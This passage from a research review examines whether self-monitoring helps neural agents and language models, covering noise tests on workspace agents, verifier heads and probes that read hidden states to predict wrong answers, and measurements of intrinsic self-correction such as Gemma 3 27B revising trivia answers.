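For the last experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace after the agent had written to it and before the rest of the agent read it, then measured how much noise it took to bring accuracy on the reports down to 75 percent. Workspace-only agents reached that point at a noise level of about 0.04, or 4 percent of the normal spread of values in the workspace. The broadcast carried the noise straight to the part that chooses actions. Two standard remedies did not raise the threshold, which was 0.033 with regularization and 0.035 when agents were trained with noise already in the workspace.

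The Self-Model agents were far more robust to noise, with accuracy still above 80 percent at a noise level of 0.50, the highest Phua tried. This looks like what an engineer would hope for from a monitor that filters bad signals out of a shared workspace.

But the agents remained robust when Phua switched the Self-Model off and let the part that chooses actions read the noisy workspace directly, so they did not need the Self-Model at the moment of acting. Phua accepts this and attributes the robustness to the design and training of this family of agents as a whole. Phua's summary is that broadcasting provides capacity and higher-order monitoring provides "quality control", but this is a stronger claim than the result supports.

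A narrow channel alone doesn't seem to explain it either. In a pilot with five agents per condition, Phua gave workspace agents a learned compressor as wide as the Self-Model, and they failed at a noise level of 0.023. Three of the five Self-Model agents kept working up to 0.50, and the other two failed at about 0.17.

The confidence training remains a plausible explanation. A network trained to predict whether it is correct, as well as to choose actions, may learn to store the cues in a form that noise doesn't easily disturb. If so, learning to monitor itself made the agent more robust, but the agent didn't need the monitor after training. A workspace-only agent with the same confidence training, which the first experiment also lacked, would test this.

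Tolerating noise also differed from coping with new conditions. Across the agent types, those with more broadcasting tended to lose more accuracy when test conditions differed from those in training (a correlation of about 0.39). Some of this may only be because agents performing near chance have little accuracy to lose.

### When the monitor can affect decisions

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) trained agents from scratch with and without monitors. Each agent lives on a loop with five sources of food and two predators, and its score is the number of times it eats divided by the number of times it dies. Its network has three levels of memory that change at fast, medium and slow speeds.

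Xie added three monitoring modules. One produces a confidence score and a measure of surprise, which is how much the agent's hidden states differ from the module's prediction. Another forecasts the hidden states five steps ahead. The third estimates how much is going on and uses that to adjust how heavily the agent weighs future rewards.

The modules made no measurable difference when their outputs were simply extra inputs. After 10,000 steps, agents with the modules scored 0.75 and agents without them scored 0.74, averaged over 20 runs. The confidence score barely moved, even when a predator caught the agent. In the run Xie examined most closely, it stayed near 0.47. Changing it by 0.5 had almost no effect on the agent's choice of action, so the agents had learned to ignore it.

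Xie then rewired the agents to make the signals harder to ignore. Low confidence now encouraged exploration during training, surprise triggered a broadcast between the levels of memory, and the forecast fed into the part that chooses actions. Xie tested these agents in a harder world with noisy vision, some poisonous food, and predators that switched between fast and slow pursuit. After 50,000 steps, the average scores were:

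| Agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Monitors wired into decisions | 1.08 |
| Monitors as extra inputs | 0.90 |
| Monitors trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No monitors | 1.03 |
| No monitors, larger network | 1.18 |

The agent scored higher when the monitors were wired into its decisions than when it could ignore them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Wiring them in was not significantly better than having no monitors (p = 0.67). The highest score came from a network with no monitors and about as many parameters as the monitored ones. Its lead over the wired-in monitors wasn't significant either, but it means extra capacity could account for the entire gain from the rewiring.

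Xie's explanation for the failure fits Fleming and Daw's model, in which a monitor is useful only if it has information that the original decision lacked. The modules computed their signals from hidden states the agent could already use, so they mostly gave it a delayed, less detailed copy of that information.

The confidence score was also useless for a simpler reason. Xie trained the module that produced it only to predict the agent's next hidden states, not to give good choices higher scores than bad ones. The result is good evidence against adding a confidence signal that is not trained on correctness and hoping the agent finds a use for it, but weaker evidence against monitors in general. Phua trained the confidence signal on correctness but kept it out of the agent's choices. Xie let the signal influence learning, but neither study tested a signal trained on correctness that could also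 change what the agent did next.

### Predicting one's own attention and activity

Agents with an attention schema have shown clearer gains, though mostly in controlling attention and working with others. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent to follow a ball through visual noise and catch it with a paddle, which required moving a spotlight of attention to the right place. Agents that lacked the schema from the start were worse at learning to do this.

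Here the monitor gives the agent information it needs for the task, since it is hard to steer a spotlight without knowing where it is. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes the schema's content as hints about the state of attention. It also points out that the 2021 experiment did not establish whether an agent needs a built-in schema or could learn one. An agent that got the same hints another way might do just as well, in which case the benefit would come from the information and not from a dedicated module.

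*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) compared five ways of combining attention with internal control of it in multi-agent games. The arrangement closest to an attention schema had only "marginal advantages" in preliminary tests. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted that design to image recognition in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks learned to tell pairs of objects apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Half of the networks also learned to predict their own attention, a task that made up 5 percent of their training objective.

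The networks recognized the images about equally well with or without the schema. Farrell and colleagues then gave them a different task. A "receiver" network was given a record of where a "sender" network had directed its attention and had to classify the record as genuine or scrambled, with chance accuracy at 50 percent.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
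| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema helped somewhat in the receiver and much more in the sender. To check whether extra complexity was responsible, Farrell and colleagues retrained the networks on a second set of images. The networks with schemas were no better at learning the new images, so a general benefit from extra capacity is a less likely explanation.

That check does not control for another difference between the networks. The schema networks also had a mask that switched off some of their attention, and they sent records of their attention after masking, while the other networks sent unmasked records. A pattern with many gaps may be easier to tell from a scrambled version of itself, even if the sender never learned to predict anything. Testing a network with the mask but no self-prediction would show whether the advantage comes from the schema.

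Pairs of networks with schemas also did better at coloring a picture together without painting over each other's work. Their average reward was 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without schemas and 1.91 for mixed pairs. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to color more and more of the picture, while its partner stayed cautious. Farrell and colleagues infer that a schema mainly makes a network easier for others to predict. That could help an outside monitor, although detecting scrambled attention is very different from detecting a wrong answer.

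Training a network to predict its own activity can have a similar effect without a special attention mechanism. Farrell and colleagues describe experiments, published by Premakumar and co-workers in 2024, in which networks learned image and language tasks while also predicting the activity of their own inner layers. These networks became simpler and more regular than ones trained on the task alone, and they used their parameters more efficiently. The proposed explanation is that simplifying its activity makes it easier for a network to predict itself.

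This benefit is a form of regularization, which means training methods that discourage needless complexity. The network can benefit without using its predictions to check an answer or for anything else. Better self-prediction also does not guarantee better performance. In Xie's agents, self-prediction errors fell during training, but the agents did no better than those without monitors.

### A workspace made from prompts

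Larger gains come from a system built around full-sized language models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Hsing, 2026) presents this system, MIRROR, as a test of global workspace theory. A language model plays three roles in it. In the first, it writes short notes on the user's goals, the logic of the conversation and the facts worth remembering. In the second, it turns these notes into a first-person narrative of at most 3,000 tokens, which it rewrites after every exchange. In the third, it talks to the user with the narrative in its context.

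Hsing tested it on conversations in which the user mentions something that makes certain activities unsafe, the talk moves on, and the user later asks about one of those activities. In one example, a user with trauma from an avalanche asks about a skiing trip in the Alps. Across seven models from 2025 or earlier, the average success rate rose from 69 to 84 percent, as judged by another language model. The gains ranged from 7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

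Removing parts of the system showed that the narrative produced most of the improvement. The narrative alone improved every model by 5 to 20 percentage points, while the notes alone added 0 to 21. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with just the narrative (87 percent) than with the whole system (82 percent). Because these comparisons have a working baseline, they are more informative about performance than Phua's lesions.

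However, the narrative mostly tracks the user. It is based on written notes and its own previous version, not on the model's hidden states, and it includes no estimate of whether an answer is likely to be right. The prompt instructs the model to pick out the most important facts and plan for the user's next question, which is very close to what the test rewards. A plain summary of the user's needs, rewritten after every turn, might do equally well, but Hsing did not test one. In *MIRROR*, a fuller account of the same system, Hsing (2025) predicts that writing in the first person will make the model more coherent than writing in the third, but doesn't report a comparison.

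The gain might also come from MIRROR's additional model calls. Hsing compared MIRROR with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that could reason at length before each reply. That version scored 77 percent, 2 points above the plain model, so extra computation within a single turn was not enough to produce the gain. But the long reasoning was discarded after each reply, while MIRROR's narrative carried over to the next one. The comparison is good evidence that keeping notes helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the notes need to be about the system itself.

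Average success rose by 41 percent in relative terms when three people's preferences conflicted with the user's safety, by 16 percent when two people's did, and by 21 percent when no one's did. These results only partly support Hsing's argument that the improvement was greatest in conversations with many competing demands, where a workspace should help most.

The system also had a weakness similar to that of Phua's noisy workspace. When a call to the model failed while the system was writing its notes, the bad input corrupted the narrative. The design had no check for this error, which passed from the narrative to the part that talks to the user and affected every later reply until someone reset the system.

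### The control that is missing

A decisive experiment would give Phua's workspace-only agent a confidence output that reads the workspace directly. The output would need the same training on correctness as the Self-Model agents received, and the agent would need about as many parameters as they have. If its AUROC also reached 0.92, the separate module would be unnecessary. If the agent also withstood the noise, the training would explain that too.

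A few further versions would separate the other explanations:

| Version of the agent | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Self-Model trained on shuffled records of right and wrong | The effect of an extra module and an extra training task |
| Self-Model whose training cannot alter the rest of the agent | What a monitor can learn by reading existing states |
| Random numbers in place of the Self-Model's output, from the start of training | The effect of a larger input to the part that chooses actions |

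Xie proposes the random-number version for the predator world, along with a design that independently varies whether each module is present and whether it is connected to decisions.

Testing whether monitoring reduces mistakes would also require an agent that can act on its confidence, for example by looking at the cue again. Extra looks would help any agent, so the comparison agent should get the same number at random moments. The monitored agent's only advantage would then be the timing of its extra looks.

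## Verifier heads and probes that read a model's hidden states

In most research on monitoring in full-sized language models, researchers take a finished model and, without changing its weights, train a small classifier to predict from its hidden states whether each answer is right. Phua's comparison lacked this kind of direct confidence output. The classifier often works well, but that alone doesn't show that reading the hidden states helps, because someone who sees only the question and the answer can also predict many errors.

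### How to make a verifier head

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to score solutions to school math problems and used the scores to choose among many attempts. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model an extra output that estimated, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built a much simpler head for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They first collected the model's answers to questions from two datasets. About 98 percent came from SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. Software then compared each answer with a reference answer and labeled it right or wrong. In the held-out evaluation set, 81 percent of the answers were right.

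For each answer, they recorded the 2,304 numbers in the hidden state after the last layer, at the answer's last token. This is the only position where the model has processed the whole question and answer. The head rescales each number using its average and spread in the training data, then combines them into a value between 0 and 1, as Yuan and colleagues' probe does. It has 2,305 parameters, one weight per number plus a constant, compared with about two billion in the model.

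Training adjusts those parameters to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy. For a single answer,

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the head's estimate that the answer is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average loss is lowest when each estimate equals the true chance of being right, given what the head can read. Developers often give wrong answers extra weight because they are rarer, which improves their detection but makes the estimates too low overall.

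The last step is to choose a threshold. Answers that score above it go straight to the user, and a person reviews the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, 95 percent of the answers that passed were right, and 76 percent of all right answers passed. Since 81 percent of all the answers were right, the head must have flagged about 83 percent of the wrong ones.

The head's AUROC was 0.88, while that of the model's stated confidence was close to chance. The stated confidence was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.07 against 0.22 for the head. But the stated confidence took only eight values across 10,705 answers and stayed near the overall success rate, so no threshold could separate the wrong answers from the rest. Developers can fix the head's calibration by rescaling its scores, but rescaling the stated confidence would not make it better at ranking answers.

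Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a larger head, with about 5 million parameters, that reads the final-layer hidden states for every token and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. On competition mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 for a small Qwen model, compared with 0.86 for a probe that read only the final answer token. It was almost as accurate after 40 percent of a solution as at the end, so a system could use it to stop failing attempts early. For the largest model they tested, with 20 billion parameters, generating the data and training the head cost about $25. On that model's mathematics solutions, however, the head did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the written text (0.85 against 0.92).

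### What happens to the flagged answers

Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 answers right, and a verifier head flags 60 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 75.0% |
| Flagged | 75 | 150 | 225 | 33.3% |
| Not flagged | 675 | 100 | 775 | 87.1% |

If the system discards the flagged answers, accuracy among the answers that reach the user rises from 75 to 87.1 percent, but the model is no better at the task. The user gets 675 right answers instead of 750, along with 100 unflagged errors.

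The benefit therefore depends on what happens to the 225 flagged answers. If a reviewer corrects all the errors among them, 900 of the 1,000 answers end up right. If the model tries those questions again from scratch, it must get more than a third of them right to improve on its original 750 correct answers, and those questions are probably among the hardest for it.

The same head would also be less useful on a better model. If 950 of the 1,000 answers were right, it would flag 30 errors and 95 correct answers, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. Accuracy would rise only from 95 percent for all the answers to 97.7 percent for those it didn't flag.

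These calculations assume that the head works as well in use as it did in testing. Alves and Vermeersch's head carried over only modestly to unfamiliar datasets. Its AUROC was 0.62 on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, even though a small part of the head's training data came from that test. Asking the model to judge its own answers scored 0.66, but with only 164 questions the difference could be chance. Servedio and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, so their results may not carry over to text a model writes itself.

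### Heads trained together with the model

A head on a frozen model can use only information that the model already represents in a form the head can read. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) relaxes this limit for a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens. The verifier runs the same network as the writer, but with extra weights trained along with the head. The extra weights and the head together amount to about 1 percent of the model's parameters. The extra weights let the verifier rearrange the model's representations so that information about success is easier to read, while the writer stays the same.

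This verifier also affects the answer while the model is writing it. It scores the draft each time the model finishes a block of text. If the score is low, the system generates alternatives for that block and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it can replace a bad passage before building on it. The alternatives add computation, so a fair comparison would generate the same number at random moments, as with the extra looks in the small-agent experiment.

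*Verification-Aware Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) trains a verifier head jointly with the small draft model used in speculative decoding. The draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The head learns to predict which tokens the larger model will accept, and its loss also changes the draft model's hidden states. The main experiments don't use the head after training, so any benefit in them must come from the training and not from monitoring while the model runs. A training effect is also a plausible explanation for the noise tolerance of Phua's agents. The head's labels record agreement with the larger model, so an error that both models make would count as a success.

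*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to check its own solutions without a verifier head. The model receives a problem and one of its own solutions, outputs a verdict on whether the solution is correct, and is rewarded if the verdict matches the label. The verdict is part of the model's ordinary output, which makes it easier to use, but the monitor is no longer separate from the system it monitors.

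### Reading the inside and reading the outside

Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers that saw only the passage, question and answer. These reached an AUROC of 0.80, as did the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The head's 0.88 is a real advantage over both. However, each of the other methods used only one kind of information from outside the hidden states, and an overseer could combine several.

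Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much adding hidden states to other signals improved error detection in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their baseline used the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated attempts. In one task, the models had to give the catalog number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness from its description, and an error meant inventing a number. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by only 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06, though the second fell to 0.04 when the baseline included the model's full response.

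The first task left very little room for improvement, because for one of the models a classifier that saw only the catalog number already had an AUROC of 0.98. The multiple-choice result is more informative, and there the hidden states did add some information. Using them may also take less compute, since a head can read them from a single attempt, while checking agreement requires the model to answer several times.

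*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with simple features of the prompt, such as the question's subject and broad difficulty. Using the hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, and made them worse on one group of questions. The paper attributes this to correctness being a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. Refusal is different because the model itself determines whether to refuse, so its internal states must contain the information that produces the refusal.

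Even when probes predict a model's success much better than its token probabilities do, the same information may be visible in the model's text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe read a small model's hidden states during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But a second language model, trained to make the same prediction from the text of those 48 tokens, did about as well.

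That study also found a flaw in earlier tests of this kind, which read the model's states just before the line that gave the final answer. In 56 percent of the cases checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe that seemed to predict success might only have been evaluating an answer the model had already written.

### The case for hidden knowledge

If a model's hidden states contain facts that it fails to express, a head that reads them could do more than warn of errors. Gekhman and colleagues tried to define such "hidden knowledge" precisely. Their measure works like AUROC but compares only candidate answers to the same question. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its internal computations scores higher on this measure than every method based on its output probabilities. In the Volvo case, which had eight pairs of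 a correct and a wrong answer, the model's probabilities for the answers ranked three pairs correctly, its self-check five, and the probe all eight.

To keep the probe from simply learning the facts, the researchers let no person, company or other entity appear in both the training and test questions, and they trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer. Across the test questions, the probe's score beat the best output-based score by 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama, all models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a smaller trial on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5 percent. The gap varies too much to assume that every model has a lot of knowledge that its outputs don't show.

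On about 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But a verifier head or probe can only choose among answers the model produces. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe pick from the 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the true answer to the list whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0 percent, but outside an experiment nobody could supply that answer.

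The comparison also favors the probe because it was trained on labeled answers, while the output-based methods used the model's probabilities as they were. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires an internal method to beat all possible output-based methods, but they could test only a few. A better way of using the outputs might close some of the gap.

A similar study leaves the same doubt. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. With Gemma 2 2B, this method picked the right answer to 66.5 percent of school science questions, compared with 44.4 percent when picking the answer whose words the model gave the highest probability. Across five models, the method's advantage was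 up to 32 percentage points on science and general knowledge, and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

This baseline scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. A model that sees all the options can compare them and may choose better, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states contain more than the model can express. The especially large gap on TruthfulQA may arise because a model tends to repeat a popular misconception even when its hidden states distinguish it from the truth.

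The study also suggests why heads often fail on new kinds of questions. In two of the three models, the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles to one another, so a head that learned one of them would have learned little about the others.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also finds evidence of unexpressed knowledge, but it uses the answers of 13 models instead of their hidden states. It concludes that the strongest models have stored nearly all the facts tested and that their main difficulty is recall. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Ordinary reasoning may therefore provide much of the benefit that people hope to get from reading hidden states.

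### Reading one's own states and reading another model's

Even if a model's hidden states contain useful information about whether it will answer correctly, they may not be a better source than another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on those of the other two models. Every probe predicted whether the first model would answer correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question, before any model had answered.

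The questions came from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage in predicting its success. Probes on another model's states predicted it as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematical ones. Gemma's own states predicted its success on factual questions better than other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

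Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. This overlap creates an agreement confound, in which a signal about one model's success can look like a signal about another's. For example, a probe that perfectly predicted Llama's success but had no information about Qwen would still predict Qwen's result correctly on about 80 percent of the factual questions.

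To remove it, they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, without retraining the probes. On factual questions, each model's own states now gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect score. When they added Qwen-3-32B as a stronger rival source, the original three models had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, which was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations.

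On mathematics, probes on a model's own hidden states had no advantage over probes on another model's, even where the models disagreed. On one of the two mathematics datasets, probes on the other model did better at most depths. On facts, a model's own hidden states gave no advantage in the early layers, but an advantage grew from roughly the tenth layer onward. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies mostly in its structure, which any capable model can represent.

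The factual advantage is probably real, but the test may exaggerate it. On the selected questions, exactly one of the two models is right, so a probe that had learned to rely on signs of the other model's success would be misled. This would not happen if the models had no signals of their own about success, so the difference still suggests that such signals exist. The advantage is harder to use in practice, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify these questions.

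Ghasemabadi and Niu found a similarly small advantage for a model's own hidden states in judging finished answers. They trained a head on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it to judge mathematics solutions by a related model with 4 billion. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the larger model's own head. The two models' hidden states differ in size, so the smaller model presumably had to read the larger one's written solutions. If so, it was an outside monitor that took less compute to run than the model it judged. It worked best when the two models wrote in a similar style.

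*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same comparison to predictions of behavior. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how each model would behave if a prompt changed. When trained on data about the other model, each predicted that model's behavior as well as that model predicted its own. These results don't rule out other kinds of privileged access, and Ashuach and colleagues did not test signals that arise after a model has answered, such as the one in Gemma 3 27B.

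### Truth and endorsement

A probe can predict correctness without detecting it. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones when asked to judge them, so a probe trained to separate right from wrong may instead learn to separate endorsed from rejected. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined the cases where these two properties conflict:

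| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Both agree | Conflict |
| Answer is wrong | Conflict | Both agree |

Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and kept one correct and one wrong answer where both occurred. Lu then asked each model to judge whether each answer was correct, and kept only the pairs for which both judgments were confident. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before the model received the request to judge it.

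One of Lu's probes was the average difference between hidden states for correct and wrong answers, calculated without using the model's judgments. Lu fitted it on mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse, for each of four models. In all eight tests, the probe followed the model's judgment more often than correctness when the two conflicted. It scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected in 57 to 87 percent of pairs.

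A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose hidden states contain one signal for correctness, of strength *a*, and another for the model's endorsement, of strength *b*. A probe built by comparing endorsed correct answers with rejected wrong ones picks up both signals. When the two conflict, the probe's average score for a wrong, endorsed answer exceeds its average score for a correct, rejected one by an amount proportional to *b*² − *a*², so the probe scores the wrong answer higher on average if endorsement is the stronger signal.

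Lu then estimated the two signals separately. The endorsement signal carried over between mathematics and films in all eight tests (AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93). The correctness signal did not carry over, and it tended to rank the conflicting answers in the wrong order (AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44). A probe's success on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that it detects truth, because the endorsement signal may be what carries over.

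Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. They found that when an error comes from a learned association, the hidden states closely resemble those for a correct answer, and standard detectors fail. Errors without such an association form a distinct cluster and are easier to detect.

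These findings don't show that every probe merely copies the model's opinion. The Volvo probe contradicted the model's self-check, and Alves and Vermeersch's head separated right from wrong answers much better than the model did when asked. Lu deliberately chose confident conflicts and tested simple averages, not heads fitted to a particular task. Still, people need an error monitor most when a model confidently endorses a wrong answer, and a high AUROC over all answers can hide failure in those cases. Developers could check for this failure by reporting a head's performance on those cases separately.

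### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain certain information, but leaves open whether the model uses it and whether developers could build a system that does. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that all attempts to use a probe to improve the model's answers failed. These included pushing the model's hidden states in the direction the probe read, giving the model more computation on questions the probe marked as hard, and training a small adapter to respond to the probe's signal. The study covered one family of small models, so other methods or models might do better.

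Withholding the 30 percent of answers that the probe scored lowest did raise accuracy on the rest, by 4.2 percentage points. The probe also chose among finished answers better than chance, but simple features such as answer length and the model's token confidence did about as well. When several attempts were available, adding the early probe to a measure of their agreement brought no measurable improvement in deciding which answers to withhold.

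To find out whether a model itself uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this by restoring a hidden state after scrambling the answer. Researchers use concept injection to apply the same test to what models report about themselves. They don't need to show that the model uses the signal when a verifier head triggers a review or a second attempt, because the surrounding software uses the head's score either way. This can reduce the number of mistakes that reach people, even if the model makes just as many.

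## Language models checking and correcting their own answers

A verifier head relies on other software to act on its score, but a language model can reread its answer, judge it and write a new one itself. To succeed, it must detect that the answer is wrong, decide to change it, and produce a better one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the task similarly but also treats locating the error as a separate ability, since a model may detect that a solution is wrong without identifying which line contains the error.

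### Errors fixed and correct answers spoiled

Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The effect on accuracy is therefore

net gain = errors fixed − correct answers spoiled.

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and revising its answers fixes a share *f* of its errors but makes a share *s* of its correct answers wrong. Its accuracy then changes by (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*. At 50 percent accuracy, revision helps if *f* is larger than *s*, but at 95 percent, *f* must be more than 19 times *s*, because the model has 19 correct answers for every error.

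Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured both quantities. They had models answer a question and then reconsider the answer without any outside help. The tasks included logic formulas, a set of hard reasoning problems called BBEH, and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Some of their results, as percentages of all questions, were:

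| Model and task | Right at first | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, logic formulas | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH multiple choice | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

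In the logic task, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about as many answers as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but changed even more from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, showing no judgment about which clues needed replacing, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

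Gains were larger on BBEH tasks whose answers other language models had rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from more computation.

### How Gemma 3 27B revised its trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 27B in three steps. The model first answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it received the question with its answer and judged the answer correct or incorrect with a single letter. Finally, it received its verdict as well and answered the question again.

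Gemma approved most of its answers, right or wrong, but its verdict strongly affected whether it changed a wrong one:

| Gemma's verdict on its wrong answer | Number of errors | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 540 | 528 |
| Correct | 1,224 | 328 |
| Total | 1,764 | 856 |

Gemma did not always change the answers it flagged, and more than a third of the changes were to wrong answers it had just approved. About a third of the changed answers were right, whether or not Gemma had flagged the original.

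Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent, a net gain of 3.7 percentage points or about 267 questions. A third of 856 is about 285 errors fixed, or 3.9 points, which roughly accounts for the gain. The study's significance test depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so working backward from its result gives a more exact estimate of about 310 errors fixed and 40 correct answers made wrong.

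Gemma therefore fixed about 18 percent of its errors and spoiled less than 1 percent of its correct answers. Because it usually approved its own answers, it missed most of its mistakes but also left its correct answers largely intact. Better detection alone would not have been enough. If Gemma had changed all 1,764 wrong answers, and succeeded as often as it did on the wrong answers it actually changed, its accuracy would have reached only about 84 percent.

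Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, detected half of its errors, and its score rose from 58.5 to 63.2 percent. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 27 percent of the time. Gemma also gained 2.3 points on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

### What the internal signal does

A probe of Gemma's hidden state at the line break after a wrong answer predicted whether the model would detect the error. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence and token probabilities combined.

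Kumaran and colleagues trained the probe to predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right, so the figure of 0.96 does not mean that Gemma had nearly perfect information about its errors. Across all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Like the endorsement signal that Lu found, the score mainly shows what the model will approve.

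A second probe at the same position predicted, with an AUROC of 0.61, which changed answers would be right. Stated confidence and the other outputs did no better than chance. This suggests that the model has some information about which errors it can fix. But the signal is weak, so a system that used it to decide when to try again would gain little.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the signal affects Gemma's verdict by scrambling the answer and then restoring the model's internal state at the line break. They measured Gemma's sensitivity to errors, which is zero when its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Scrambling lowered sensitivity from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line-break state raised it to 0.89. Restoring the state one token later had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict there too. The model evidently used the information at the line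 break but not at the later token.

In the reverse experiment, they left the answer intact and blanked out individual hidden states. Blanking out the line break had almost no effect. Blanking out the answer's last token in layer 27 lowered sensitivity to 0.82, and blanking out both positions lowered it to 0.31. The line break can therefore support error detection, but Gemma doesn't depend on it because the end of the answer carries much of the same information.

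These experiments all measured how the interventions affected Gemma's verdict, not its second answer. They show that the signal helps Gemma judge whether an answer is wrong, but not whether it helps Gemma produce a better one.

### An evaluator that nobody designed

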